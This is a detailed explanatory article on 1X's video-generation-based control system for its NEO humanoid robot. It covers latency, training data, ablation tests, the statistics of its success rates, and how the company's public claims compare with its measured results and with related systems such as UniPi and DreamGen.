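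1X then averages the IDM's estimates from several noise values and overlapping pairs of frames (1 and 9, 2 and 10, and so on) to make the motion smooth. If the window advances one frame at a time, as it does in DreamGen, each moment away from the ends of the clip falls inside eight windows. With *K* noise values per window, each average combines 8*K* estimates. If their errors were independent, the typical error would shrink by a factor of √(8*K*), but the real gain must be smaller because overlapping windows share most of their frames. If the video puts the orange five centimetres too far away, every window will contain that error and averaging won't remove it. Averaging also brings back some of the risk of blending two incompatible movements, although this matters little when the frames allow only one plausible movement.

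1X also used the IDM to choose between versions of the video model. It generated videos for situations in which the robot's movements had already been recorded, ran the IDM on the videos, and compared the extracted movements with the recorded ones. The comparison used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence in time to fit the other, so a video in which NEO reaches correctly but a little late scores only slightly worse.

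1X also uses measurements from the IDM to reject videos whose motion is infeasible, a procedure known as rejection sampling. 1X gives neither the measurements nor the threshold. Rejection can catch an arm that jumps, but it may miss a phantom grasp, because the arm moves normally. Replacing rejected videos also takes time. If half of all videos failed and the server made them one after another, the average wait would double to 24 seconds. Making several at once avoids the delay but needs more processors. In nearly all its published trials, 1X generated only one video per attempt.

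Jang and colleagues replayed extracted movements in a simulator to find out whether bad results came from the IDM or the videos. They attributed most of them to the videos. If the same is true of 1X's system, a better video model would help more than a better IDM.

### Seventeen seconds for five seconds of movement

Each cycle takes 11 seconds for the video, one for the IDM and five for the movement, or 17 in total. A task with one minute of movement needs twelve cycles, which take 12 × 17 = 204 seconds if run in sequence. NEO would stand still for 144 of those seconds. The calculation leaves out the time to send pictures and movements over the network, which 1X does not report.

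1X's system generates five seconds of video in 11 seconds, which is fast for this method. *ExoActor* (2026) describes another humanoid system that generates a complete video before the robot moves. That system takes 13.2 seconds of computing per second of video, or 66 seconds for five seconds of video, although the two systems may run on very different hardware.

The server could save time by generating the next video while NEO is still moving. It would have to start from the last frame of the previous generated video, since NEO would not yet have finished moving. If the IDM also ran in parallel with the video model, the one-minute task would take about 138 seconds. But each new plan would begin from a predicted kitchen instead of the real one, and Ma and colleagues found that errors build up when a video model continues its own output. For NEO to move without pauses, the server would have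 to produce five seconds of video in five seconds or less, so the video model would need to be at least 2.2 times as fast.

### Acting without looking again

NEO executes each five-second plan open-loop, without revising it along the way. The motor controllers can still push the joints towards their targets, as on other robots that follow target positions. NEO's limbs also yield a little on contact, which makes small errors matter less.

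But open-loop execution rules out reactive tasks, in which the right movement depends on something that happens along the way. If the system takes a new picture after each cycle, NEO would respond to an event just before the picture after about 12 seconds. If the event happened just after the picture, the next picture would come 17 seconds later, and the new plan would take another 12 seconds. NEO's reaction time would be between 12 and 29 seconds, too slow to catch a falling cup or pass a plate to somebody who moves.

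Tasks that depend on contact are difficult for a related reason. A person unscrewing a stiff lid feels it slip and grips harder, but the generated video contains no forces, and the plan cannot change when the lid slips. A person pouring watches the bowl and stops when it is full, while a plan made 12 seconds earlier has to predict that moment. 1X names pouring and drawing among the tasks that remained difficult, and says faster inference is necessary for reactive and contact-rich work.

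Recovery is the third casualty, and it matters most for long tasks. Assume that each five-second segment succeeds 80% of the time, that segments are independent, and that one failure ruins the task. All twelve segments of a one-minute task then succeed with probability

0.8¹² ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. To complete the task 80% of the time, NEO would need to succeed on 98.2% of segments. The 80% is only an assumption, and real segments are not independent: an orange held badly in one segment is more likely to fall in the next.

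A robot that looks again after each segment can retry the ones that failed. On the same assumptions, a few extra attempts make an enormous difference:

| Attempts allowed per segment | Chance that a segment succeeds | Chance that all twelve succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 7% |
| 2 | 96% | 61% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 91% |

The table applies only if the system detects every failure and can try again afterward. The robot can retry after dropping an orange onto the counter, but not after breaking a glass.

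### Replanning

1X wants to combine closed-loop replanning with a memory of things the camera cannot currently see. It expects this to help reduce drift, the build-up of small errors in position, and to help NEO recover from mistakes. For example, after NEO puts the orange in the lunch box and closes the lid, the current camera image no longer shows whether the orange is inside, so a system without memory might go looking for it.

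Frequent replanning would be very slow at the January speed. If NEO executed only the first second of each video and then made a new plan, each second of movement would require 12 seconds of computing, and the one-minute task would take 13 minutes. If NEO looks again only every five seconds, the task still takes the 204 seconds calculated above, but NEO can't correct a grasp while its hand is closing. Useful closed-loop control therefore requires much faster generation.

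As of early December 2026, 1X does not appear to have published a faster version of this pipeline or tests of a closed-loop one. Eric Jang, who co-wrote the company's 2024 post on world models, left shortly after the January announcement. In *leaving 1x* (2026), he wrote that 1X had several works under way that "greatly advance general autonomy".

Other researchers save time by training a policy with the help of video prediction but skipping the video when the robot acts. According to *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026), a system called Fast-WAM, running on a single workstation graphics card, takes 538 milliseconds per step when it predicts video together with the movements, and 103 milliseconds without the video. At about ten steps per second, a robot can correct its hand if the orange starts to roll. The drawback is that there is no video of the plan for anyone to inspect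 or reject before the robot moves.

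## What was the model trained on?

1X trained the January 2026 model's video generator in three stages, each with footage closer to what NEO's own cameras record. The IDM, which turns the generated video into movements, had separate training data. 1X gives these amounts:

| Model and stage | Data | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Video model, pretraining | Web video, amount undisclosed | How people and objects generally move |
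| Video model, second stage | 900 hours of egocentric human video | How hands handle objects, from the person's own viewpoint |
| Video model, third stage | 70 hours of NEO recordings | What NEO looks like and how its joints move |
| IDM | 400 hours of unfiltered robot recordings | Which joint movements produce which changes in the picture |

### What each stage adds

Most of the model's general knowledge, such as how an orange rolls or a lid swings on its hinge, comes from web video. 1X started from a 14-billion-parameter model that already had this knowledge, though it later planned to pretrain its own. 1X did not test how much model size matters, but *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) did for DreamZero, NVIDIA's video-based policy. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version completed 50% of the steps on average, and the 5-billion-parameter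 version completed 21%. The smaller model made more errors in its videos, and the robot acted on them.

Web video often shows people from across a room, while egocentric video shows hands reaching in from the camera's side, much as NEO's cameras show its own hands. 1X reports that after 900 hours of egocentric video, the model had learned general ways of handling objects but still struggled to generate videos of NEO. For example, a model at that stage might turn NEO's hand into a human one as it reaches for the orange.

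The 70 hours of NEO recordings correct this. Ten operators could record that much in about a day, but 1X selected these hours for quality, so the original recording must have taken longer.

For the IDM, by contrast, 1X left the recordings unfiltered, including random play. An IDM trained only on picking and placing would have many examples of an arm reaching down and lifting, but few of an arm sweeping from side to side, as in ironing. 1X says the broader data lets the IDM track NEO's motions anywhere.

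An experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this choice. They trained one version of DreamZero on 500 hours of varied robot recordings and another on 500 hours in which operators repeated 70 tasks many times. The version trained on varied data reached 50% task progress, and the other reached 33%. Their explanation is that the video model has already learned most of what it needs, so robot data mainly serves to link pictures to movements, which requires many different movements in many settings. DreamZero learns to predict both video and movements in one network, whereas 1X separated the two jobs and could therefore train the video model on tidy examples and the IDM on messy ones.

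1X used 400 to 470 hours of robot data in total; it does not say whether the 70 hours are part of the 400. This is far less than the tens of thousands of hours that 1X says VLAs need, but close to the roughly 500 hours that Ye and colleagues collected for DreamZero.

### What "never trained on" means

Nearly all of the 70 hours show NEO picking things up or putting them down. By number of segments, 69.4% are picks, 29.3% are places and 1.3% are something else. If the segments are of similar length, that last group comes to about an hour. (1X's caption gives 98.5% for picks and places combined, but its own figures add up to 98.7%.) 1X also restricted the data to work at a table with the hands in view.

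1X said that NEO's dataset contained no examples of ironing or hair-brushing. It must have meant the robot recordings, because the web video used in training almost certainly shows many people doing these things. In its technical post, 1X attributes NEO's ability to use both hands together and to interact with people to the web and egocentric video.

A task that NEO "was never trained on" is therefore one for which the video model had no robot examples, although it may have trained on many videos of people doing it. The claim is still important, because robot examples are the expensive part of the training data, but it is weaker than a claim that the model had no examples at all. 1X has not reported how often its test tasks appear in the human video, so scrubbing a dish could appear there hundreds of times or never.

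Videos of people doing a task can help a robot a lot when its own training data lacks that task. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) trained a two-armed robot with simple grippers to put objects in a basket. With robot data alone, it succeeded 60% of the time with familiar objects and 10% of the time with unfamiliar ones. Adding videos of people doing the task with the unfamiliar objects raised success with those objects to 60%. This is a more favourable case than general footage of housework, because the people followed the same task instructions as the robot and the researchers extracted their hand movements from the video.

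The new tasks also differ in how far they depart from picking and placing. They often combine a familiar grasp with an unfamiliar motion. To open a sliding door, NEO grasps the handle, much as it would to pick up an object, and then pulls sideways. To iron, it grasps the iron and then has to keep it flat against the cloth while moving it.

1X did not filter the IDM's recordings, so they could include some of the test tasks. This would not undermine the claim, because the IDM extracts movements from pairs of frames. Recordings of ironing could make those movements more accurate, but the video model would still have to predict what ironing looks like.

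### Longer captions

A video model learns what words mean from the captions on its training clips. Many egocentric datasets have only brief captions, such as "wash dish". That caption may appear on a clip of a hand rubbing a plate with a sponge and on a clip of a hand holding a plate under a tap, so it gives the model little help in telling the two motions apart.

1X therefore had a vision-language model write a more detailed caption for each clip, a technique called caption upsampling. The first clip's new caption might be "the left hand holds a white plate over the sink while the right hand rubs it in circles with a yellow sponge". 1X took the idea from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, which follows requests more closely because it was trained on descriptive captions.

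According to 1X, longer captions help because they resemble the text that the video model had already trained on and because they describe the motion more clearly. A caption can be wrong, for example if it names the wrong hand, and 1X does not report how often this happened.

### Choosing a checkpoint

1X chose the video model's checkpoint by the dynamic time warping distance between the robot's recorded movements and those that the IDM extracted from generated videos. If *a* is the recorded sequence and *b* the extracted one, the software computes

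*D*(*i*, *j*) = |*a*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ| + the smallest of *D*(*i* − 1, *j*), *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) and *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1)

*D*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest cost of matching the first *i* values of *a* with the first *j* values of *b*, in order, where one value may match several consecutive values in the other sequence. The distance is *D* at the end of both sequences.

Suppose that NEO's elbow turned 30 degrees in the recording, and that two checkpoints produced the following videos:

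| Source | Elbow angle at five moments | Sum of differences, moment by moment | Dynamic time warping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0, 10, 20, 30, 30 | | |
| Checkpoint A | 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Checkpoint B | 0, 10, 20, 24, 24 | 12 | 12 |

Checkpoint A makes the right movement slightly late. Checkpoint B starts on time but stops six degrees short, so the hand might close in front of the orange. A moment-by-moment comparison ranks B higher, while dynamic time warping ranks A higher. A is the better choice if the orange is lying still.

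This method penalises a video that does the task differently but equally well, such as lifting the orange from the side when the operator lifted it from above. It also requires a recording of the robot doing the task. If 1X used recordings like those in its 70 hours of robot data, it selected the checkpoint best at picking and placing, which may not be the best at ironing.

### Testing the training choices on video

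1X tested whether the egocentric video and the longer captions helped by running ablations, which are experiments that leave out part of a system to see what changes. It compared a version of the model with neither, a version with only the longer captions, and the full model with both.

Each version generated videos from three sets of 500 starting images, each paired with a request:

- **In-distribution:** mostly picking and placing, as in the NEO data, but in cluttered scenes with objects in awkward positions.
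- **New tasks:** whisking in a bowl, pulling out a tissue, picking up the bigger of two objects, using both hands and so on, photographed against simple backgrounds.
- **Generated images:** picking tasks only, but with household objects and rooms that an image generator had invented, and that were unlike those in the training data.

Human annotators accepted or rejected each video based on whether it was physically plausible, whether it showed the task being completed, and whether NEO's body could do what it showed. 1X gives the acceptance rates in a chart. With 500 videos, the standard error of each rate is at most 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of more than about six points between two versions is unlikely to be due to chance.

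Longer captions raised acceptance on all three sets. Egocentric video raised it on the new tasks and the generated images, but left it unchanged or slightly lower on the in-distribution set. The generated-image tasks were all picks, which the NEO data covers thoroughly, so egocentric video seems to help with unfamiliar objects and rooms as well as unfamiliar motions.

1X suggests that egocentric video may have diluted the training mix for tasks that the NEO data already covered well. This is slightly puzzling, since 1X describes training on human video and training on NEO data as separate stages. Either the NEO stage also included some human video, or 1X means that the NEO stage did not fully undo the effects of the human video stage.

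Other groups have also found that human video can improve generalisation but reduce precision. *HumanScale* (2026) found that pretraining on egocentric video gave better results than pretraining on the same amount of robot data, especially on unseen tasks. Sun and colleagues increased the variety of their human data from 500 tasks to 6,000. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with simulated tasks, their robot policy got better at generalising and at long tasks, but worse at tasks that need precision. However, when the group pretrained its model on 15,000 hours of human video without movement labels, which is closer to what 1X did, success on the precision tasks rose from 1.25% to 16.25%. Human video therefore does not always reduce precision, and 1X's explanation is still a guess.

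### Testing them on the robot

1X then ran the same three versions on NEO. It chose six tasks: steaming a shirt, grabbing a bag of chips, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. Each version attempted each task 30 times on the same robot in the same setting, which makes 540 attempts in all. (The full model's success rates are a matter for the next section.)

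Grabbing the chips was the only in-distribution task, and all three versions did about equally well on it. This fits the annotators' verdicts, since neither change should matter much for a task the NEO data already covers.

Scrubbing the dish was the hardest task, and only the full model ever succeeded. 1X says the other two versions misinterpreted the instruction, so they failed at least partly because they hadn't learned what "scrub" looks like, rather than because they couldn't move the arm.

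The dish result is good evidence that egocentric video helps only if the full model succeeded often enough. A version that fails all 30 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly 10%, so the full model would need about six successes in 30 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The result is weaker evidence that the longer captions helped. Both failing versions lacked egocentric video, and 1X did not test egocentric video with brief captions, so the longer captions may not have been necessary.

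Small differences on the other tasks mean little. At a success rate of 50%, 30 attempts give a standard error of nine points, so two versions have to differ by about 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. 1X says it did not use blind evaluation here, unlike in its 2025 policy tests. Someone who knows which version is running may place the dish more carefully or judge a half-clean plate more leniently. 1X also did not control for the choice of checkpoint, so one version may have scored higher because its checkpoint happened to be a good one.

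1X concludes that changes which improved the videos also tended to improve the robot's success. This is plausible, and the two kinds of test agree. But 1X tested only two changes, and did not vary the amount of egocentric video. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did vary it, for a VLA that also trained on estimates of people's hand movements. That VLA's average task completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. If 1X's design benefits in a similar way, training on far more than 900 hours could improve it considerably.

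### Does NEO's humanlike body matter?

1X attributes part of its success to NEO's hardware. Its argument has three steps:

1. A video model learns from human video how people move and what happens when they touch things.
2. NEO has roughly a person's proportions and joints, and its limbs yield on contact, so it can make similar movements with similar effects on objects.
3. Videos of NEO that draw on human behaviour therefore usually show something that the real robot can do.

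1X sums this up as "What the model can visualize, NEO usually can do." The argument depends on friction and inertia as well as shape. A person's fingertips may give slightly around an orange, so a grasp that holds it for a person may send it rolling when a robot tries it with metal fingers that don't give.

In July 2026, 1X announced more humanlike hands for NEO, with 22 powered joints in the fingers and palm and three in the wrist. The joints are arranged much as in a human hand, and the thumb can press against the fingers. Tendons move the joints through low gear ratios, so a finger gives way when something pushes on it, and the hand can measure the force. The January test results predate these hands. An IDM trained on the older hands would probably need new recordings to control the new ones.

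1X's ablations support the claim that training on human video helps NEO with unfamiliar tasks. They do not test whether the video helps because NEO's body is humanlike, since every version of the model ran on NEO. To test that, 1X would have to train a model for a less humanlike robot with and without the same egocentric video and check whether the video helped it less than it helped NEO.

Human video may also help less humanlike robots. Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine tasks that were new to their robot, which has two simple grippers. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. With 20 minutes of video from another two-gripper robot instead, it rose to 55.4%. They thought the slightly larger gain was probably due to the second robot's more similar body. But the standard errors are around ten points, so both gains are uncertain and the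 1.1-point difference between them is no evidence for that explanation.

Zheng and colleagues found that human video raised the average success rate by 54% on a robot whose hands have 22 joints, and raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks they tried with a three-fingered hand. So a robot's hand doesn't have to closely match a human's for the benefit to be large, though a closer match may increase it. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists as an open question how much of the gain in Zheng's work depends on the humanlike hand.

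The best evidence that similarity matters comes from *EgoWAM* (Li, Yin et al., 2026), which changed the people's behaviour instead of the robot's body. It trained a gripper robot to put a cup on a saucer. People tended to hold the cup from the side, while the gripper had to grasp it from the front. A policy that imitated the people's movements directly did worse than one trained on robot data alone, because it attempted grasps the gripper could not perform. When the demonstrators copied the robot's grasp and viewpoint, the human data helped. A robot with a humanlike hand could in principle use the ordinary human grasp, which is 1X's point.

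However, some of Li and colleagues' results are less encouraging for 1X. Predicting future images, as 1X's model does, transferred only weakly from human video to the robot. Predicting the motion of points in three dimensions worked much better, partly because it separates the movement of objects from the movement of the person's head. People turn their heads constantly as they work, and a humanlike hand doesn't remove that difference between human and robot video. The robot also failed to learn new kinds of motion from human video. Li and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, and their largest video model had 1.3 billion parameters, so 1X's much larger model may not have the same limits.

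Ye and colleagues expect humanlike robots to need more play data because they have more joints, and the system has to learn how each one affects the picture. They also expect these robots to transfer more from human video, and suspect that this advantage will outweigh the need for more play data, but they present both ideas as hypotheses.

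## How well did it do in 1X's tests?

1X had NEO attempt eight tasks 30 times each with the January 2026 model. Each time, the system generated a single video and NEO carried out the movements extracted from it. NEO had some success at six of the tasks but never managed the other two, drawing a smiley face and pouring cereal.

1X's bar chart of success rates gives numbers for only two of the eight tasks, both zeros. From left to right, the other six are steaming a shirt, grabbing a bag of chips, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. The tasks probably run from best to worst, because the zeros come last, just after scrubbing a dish, which 1X calls its hardest task in a related experiment. If so, NEO did better at steaming a shirt, which its robot recordings did not cover, than at grabbing the chips, which closely resembled what they did cover.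 The average success rate can't exceed 75%, since two of the eight rates are zero.

The tasks were shorter than their names suggest. A generated video lasts five seconds, and 1X treats longer tasks as future work, so NEO can't have ironed a whole shirt in the "iron shirt" task. It presumably made a stroke or two across the cloth. 1X does not say what counted as success, for instance whether a crease had to disappear or how far the door had to open. It also does not say whether NEO started with the iron in its hand.

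These details can change a success rate a great deal. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) argues that a score supports a claim only together with the success criterion, the test setting, how the outcome was judged and the comparison protocol. Success with a bag of chips is easy to judge, since NEO either has hold of it or doesn't. Success at steaming is less clear-cut, and a lenient criterion could explain why it comes first in the chart.

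### What 30 attempts can show

The standard error of a success rate *p* measured over *n* attempts is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 30 attempts, this is about nine percentage points when *p* is 50% and about seven when *p* is 80%. The error bars in 1X's chart extend one standard error each way, and a range of that width contains the true rate only about two thirds of the time. A 95% range is roughly twice as wide:

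| Successes in 30 attempts | Measured rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 3% to 26% |
| 9 | 30% | 17% to 48% |
| 15 | 50% | 33% to 67% |
| 24 | 80% | 63% to 90% |

The formula gives a standard error of zero for the two tasks that NEO failed every time, but 30 failures don't prove that NEO could never pour cereal. As with the versions of the model that never scrubbed a dish, the true success rate could be nearly 10%. At a rate of 10%, NEO would fail all 30 attempts with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 2%, 30 straight failures would be more likely than not.

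1X made 30 attempts per task, which is more than in some comparable work. *Kimodo-Policy* (2026), which tested a different control system on a real humanoid, used ten per task and reported an average success rate of 45% for one version of its policy. It warns that such rates do not establish reliability beyond its own test tasks. But *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 attempts for any conclusion about a single task, and the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) arrives at about the same number for real robots. For 1X's eight tasks, that would mean 800 attempts. Each takes 17 seconds of computing and movement, so if resetting the scene took a minute, 1X could run the whole test in about 17 hours, spread over a few days, with one robot.

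The larger uncertainty is whether the results carry over to other shirts, doors and kitchens, and more attempts in one room would not resolve it. 1X compared training choices on one robot in one setting, and does not say whether the eight-task test was more varied. If NEO tried to open the same door 30 times, the result shows only how reliably it opens that door. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* says that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts.

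Not counting the chips, 1X tested NEO on seven unfamiliar tasks, and it had some success at five. If 1X had drawn those seven at random from everything an owner might ask NEO to do in five seconds, the share of such requests at which NEO sometimes succeeds could be anywhere from 29% to 96%. But 1X chose the tasks itself and didn't explain how, so the true share could be even lower.

### Choosing the best of eight videos

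When 1X asked for a tissue from a box, the model sometimes generated a video of NEO picking up the box instead. 1X found that NEO almost never succeeded when it followed a bad video like this one, so 1X tried generating eight videos at once and having NEO follow the best. NEO then pulled out a tissue in 45% of attempts, up from 30% with one video.

1X does not give the number of attempts. It cannot have been 30 per condition, because 45% of 30 is 13.5. If both conditions had the same number of attempts, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 20, with six successes in one condition and nine in the other. The improvement would then be three tissues, and if choosing a video made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 attempts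 with each. By the same method, detecting a rise from 30% to 45% would take about 160 attempts per condition.

If the two percentages are accurate, the gain is surprisingly small. Suppose that each video has an independent 30% chance of working and that somebody always picks a working one if there is one. NEO would then succeed with probability

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

or 94% of the time, about twice the rate that 1X measured.

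A simple model shows how the rest could disappear. Let *v* be the share of videos with no visible fault, and *e* the share of those that work when NEO executes them. Since visibly bad videos almost never work, the two measured rates are

one video: *v* · *e* = 0.30

best of eight: (1 − (1 − *v*)⁸) · *e* = 0.45

The solution is *v* ≈ 0.67 and *e* ≈ 0.45. Two thirds of the videos would look right, but the robot would get a tissue out of the box with fewer than half of those. A set of eight would almost always include a video that looks right, so generating eighty would not help.

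Other explanations fit the same numbers equally well:

| Assumption | One video | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Videos fail independently, and selection is perfect | 30% | 94% |
| Two thirds of videos look right, and 45% of those work on the robot | 30% | 45% |
| In 55% of scenes no video works; in the rest, two thirds do | 30% | 45% |
| Videos fail independently, but the chosen one works only 45% of the time | 30% | 45% |

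All eight videos could plausibly share the same errors because they start from the same camera image. If the model gets the distance to the tissue box wrong in one video, it will probably get it wrong in the others too.

Poor selection is also plausible, because some faults are much easier to see than others. *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, NVIDIA's overview of video-based policies, describes a video that Google's Veo 3.1 generated from a picture of a robot arm next to a toaster and a prompt to push down the lever. The arm moved smoothly, but its two-fingered gripper turned into a hand with four fingers. Anybody would reject that video, but few people would notice if a hand were two centimetres too far from the camera.

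1X says a person can select the video and a vision-language model could do it instead, but it left automated selection to future work. Customers' robots would need automated selection unless owners were willing to compare eight videos before each movement. Zhao and colleagues' result is discouraging because the AI judges' plausibility ratings in their study had almost no correlation with whether the robot succeeded.

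1X could find out which explanation is right. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) separates the two possible sources of error by running the same IDM on recorded frames and then on predicted ones. 1X could similarly have an operator use NEO to pull out a tissue, run the IDM on the recording, put the box back in exactly the same place and have NEO carry out the resulting actions. If NEO still failed about half the time, better videos would not raise its success rate much.

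The answer also affects whether NEO should try again after a failure. If failures are mostly random and each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 51% of the time. That is better than picking the best of eight videos, and it takes only 17 more seconds. If the model misjudges the distance in every video, the second attempt will probably miss too.

### How the videos go wrong

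1X reports that generated and real videos generally look alike side by side, but that the generated ones can show the robot completing a task when the real robot fails. For example, a generated video shows the tissue coming out of the box, while the real hand closes without grasping it.

The model should generate videos in which NEO succeeds at the requested task, such as pulling out a tissue, because the IDM needs a successful movement to copy. But a video is misleading if it shows success from a movement that would fail in reality. 1X's training data may make such videos more likely. The company selected its 70 hours of NEO recordings for quality, so they probably contain few failed grasps, and a model trained on few failures is less likely to generate them.

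The bias may be worst on the hardest tasks. *DreamTrue* compared predicted and actual success rates for four policies on three two-armed tasks in a simulator. A line fitted to the baseline world model's results showed an estimate nearly nine points too high for a policy that never succeeds and about right for one that always does. That model predicts the results of given movements, whereas 1X's starts from an instruction, so the size of the error may be different for 1X's model. But if the pattern holds, 1X's videos of NEO pouring cereal are less trustworthy than those of it grabbing chips.

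Depth errors make the real hand stop short of an object or go past it, and how much this matters depends on the task. NEO can be a centimetre or two off and still grab a bag of chips, because the bag is wide and soft. Steaming a shirt also tolerates small errors, because steam reaches the fabric from a short distance away. But a pen held one centimetre above the paper leaves no line, and a pen aimed one centimetre too low may slip in NEO's fingers.

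Pouring cereal is hard for a different reason. NEO has to stop at the right moment, which is difficult to do open-loop. NEO had some success with a watering can, which it also has to tilt, but watering a plant doesn't require precise aim or an exact amount of water. These explanations fit 1X's results, but 1X did not publish a count of failures by cause, which would show whether NEO needs better depth perception more than faster replanning.

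### Has anyone else tested it?

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a test or replication of the January 2026 model. Others would find it hard to rebuild without knowing the original video model and the training footage.

eWeek's *How 1X Is Teaching Its Humanoid Robot to Learn on Its Own* (2026) mentioned the missed grasps and the trouble with pouring and drawing, but gave no success rates. The Robot Report repeated the press release's main claims and left out the failures 1X described in its technical post.

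An outside test matters partly because 1X's comparison of training choices on NEO was not blind, and 1X does not describe who judged the attempts in its eight-task test or how they set up each scene. Other groups use stricter methods. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs 50 real attempts per task with each policy, in random order and without telling the evaluators which policy is running. RoboArena, the public leaderboard, uses double-blind comparisons at seven institutions.

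Independent testing of humanoids has begun, though only in simulation and not with NEO. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised ten household and industrial tasks for five episodes each, then was tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. 1X's published results lack such changes of scene. Testing each of 1X's tasks in ten scenes chosen by someone outside the company would measure generalisation much better than 30 attempts in one place.

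### "Any prompt"

1X made much broader claims in its press release than its measurements support:

| What 1X said in public | What it has measured |
|---|---|
| Users can turn "any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action" | No successes in 30 attempts at pouring cereal, and none in 30 at drawing a smiley face |
| This works even with tasks NEO has never seen | Some success at five unfamiliar tasks, each short enough for one five-second video |
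| NEO can pack a lunch box, operate a toilet seat and brush a person's hair | Film clips, with no success rates |
| NEO performs robustly in "dynamic and unpredictable environments" | No published success rates for scenes that change while NEO is acting |

Ho's statement about "any prompt" may be literally true, since the system turns a request to pour cereal into autonomous action by generating a video, extracting movements from it and having NEO execute them. But the owner also needs those movements to get the cereal into the bowl. 1X's press release included no success rates, and only the technical post reported that NEO had failed at two of the eight tasks.

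The claim about unfamiliar tasks has better support. Making any progress at ironing or opening a sliding door without robot examples of those tasks is an achievement. But without the numbers behind the bars in the chart, readers can't tell whether NEO succeeds at them usually or only occasionally.

The claim about changing surroundings is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. In the press release, 1X described NEO as "maintaining composure amid rapid environmental shifts", but in the technical post it said that reactive tasks would require faster inference. NEO may cope with an unfamiliar or unusually dark kitchen, but not with a child who moves the bowl while the robot is carrying out a plan.

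Eric Jang was more measured when he left the company nine days after the announcement. In *leaving 1x*, he called the World Model update one example of work that showed "a realistic path towards the product working", which implies that the product was not yet working as intended. In June 2026, 1X again said that its advances had enabled NEO to perform "completely unseen tasks", but it published no new success rates.

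1X argues in its technical post that NEO does not need to perform perfectly, because "nonzero success across a broad set of tasks" is enough for the robot to start improving itself. A task that NEO completes once in ten attempts is of little use to an owner, but it gives 1X successful examples that nobody had to record by teleoperation. By that standard, six nonzero results out of eight are encouraging, and the low rates matter less than they would in a finished product.

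Pouring and drawing still don't meet the standard in the published results. The standard also treats very different success rates alike. If each attempt takes 17 seconds and someone needs a minute to reset the scene, a task with a 10% success rate succeeds about once every 13 minutes. At a 1% rate, which is consistent with 30 failures in a row, it succeeds less than once every two hours.

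## How do other robot systems use predicted video?

1X says its January 2026 model follows two research systems, UniPi and DreamGen. Both generate video of a robot doing a task and use an IDM to work out the movements. A UniPi robot carries out those movements. DreamGen uses them as training data for a separate policy, and the robot runs only that policy.

### UniPi

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, treated robot control as a video-generation problem. Their system, UniPi, works in four steps:

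1. A video model with 1.7 billion parameters takes the current camera image and a written instruction, and generates ten small frames spread over the task.
2. A second model of the same size doubles the number of frames, filling in the motion between them.
3. A small IDM turns the frames into commands for a robot arm.
4. The arm carries out the commands open-loop.

The video has to start from the scene in front of the robot. Du and colleagues first took a model trained without starting pictures and forced its first frame to match the camera image, but the later frames drifted away from the real scene. They then supplied the starting picture during training too, which raised UniPi's success rate on a simulated block-placing task from 13% to 52%. Generating sparse frames first and then filling in the frames between them helped most when the instruction described one block's position relative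 to another, raising success from 39% to 53%.

Grasping was easier for UniPi than it is for NEO. Du and colleagues executed UniPi's movements only in simulation, where the nearest block attached to the gripper whenever the arm signalled contact. An arm that stopped two centimetres short could still lift the block, whereas NEO would miss it. For real robots, they generated videos but did not execute the movements. A classifier labelled 77% of those videos as ending with the task done, compared with 73% without pretraining on web images and video.

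UniPi was also slow. Du and colleagues wrote that a highly realistic video could take a minute to generate. *Any-point Trajectory Modeling for Policy Learning* (2024) reports that another group's version of UniPi took 8.14 seconds per plan, and that a smaller variant, which replanned during the task, took 4.51 seconds.

1X kept UniPi's order of operations, separate IDM and open-loop execution, but changed most of the details. 1X's video model is about eight times as large as either of UniPi's, and 1X describes no separate step for filling in frames. UniPi's IDM outputs movements directly and is trained on squared error, whereas 1X's uses flow matching.

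### DreamGen

Jang and colleagues generated their videos in advance. They further trained an existing video model, usually Wan 2.1, on teleoperated recordings of the robot they wanted to control. They adjusted only a small set of added weights, to preserve what the model had learned from web video. They then photographed new starting scenes, wrote instructions and used both to generate clips in bulk. An IDM labelled each clip with movements, and they trained a policy on the labelled clips much as they would on an operator's recordings.

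The researchers tested new behaviours on GR1, a humanoid, after training the video model on 2,884 recordings of it picking things up and putting them down. They then generated 50 clips for each of 14 new tasks and trained a policy on those clips alone. The robot scored 95% at watering flowers and 20% at ironing a shirt, with partial credit on some tasks. This was in May 2025, eight months before 1X's announcement.

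This method generates video in a data centre beforehand, so the robot never has to wait for this slow step. One set of 240,000 clips took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of one processor's time per clip. A robot running the finished policy can look at the scene again and correct its actions as it works.

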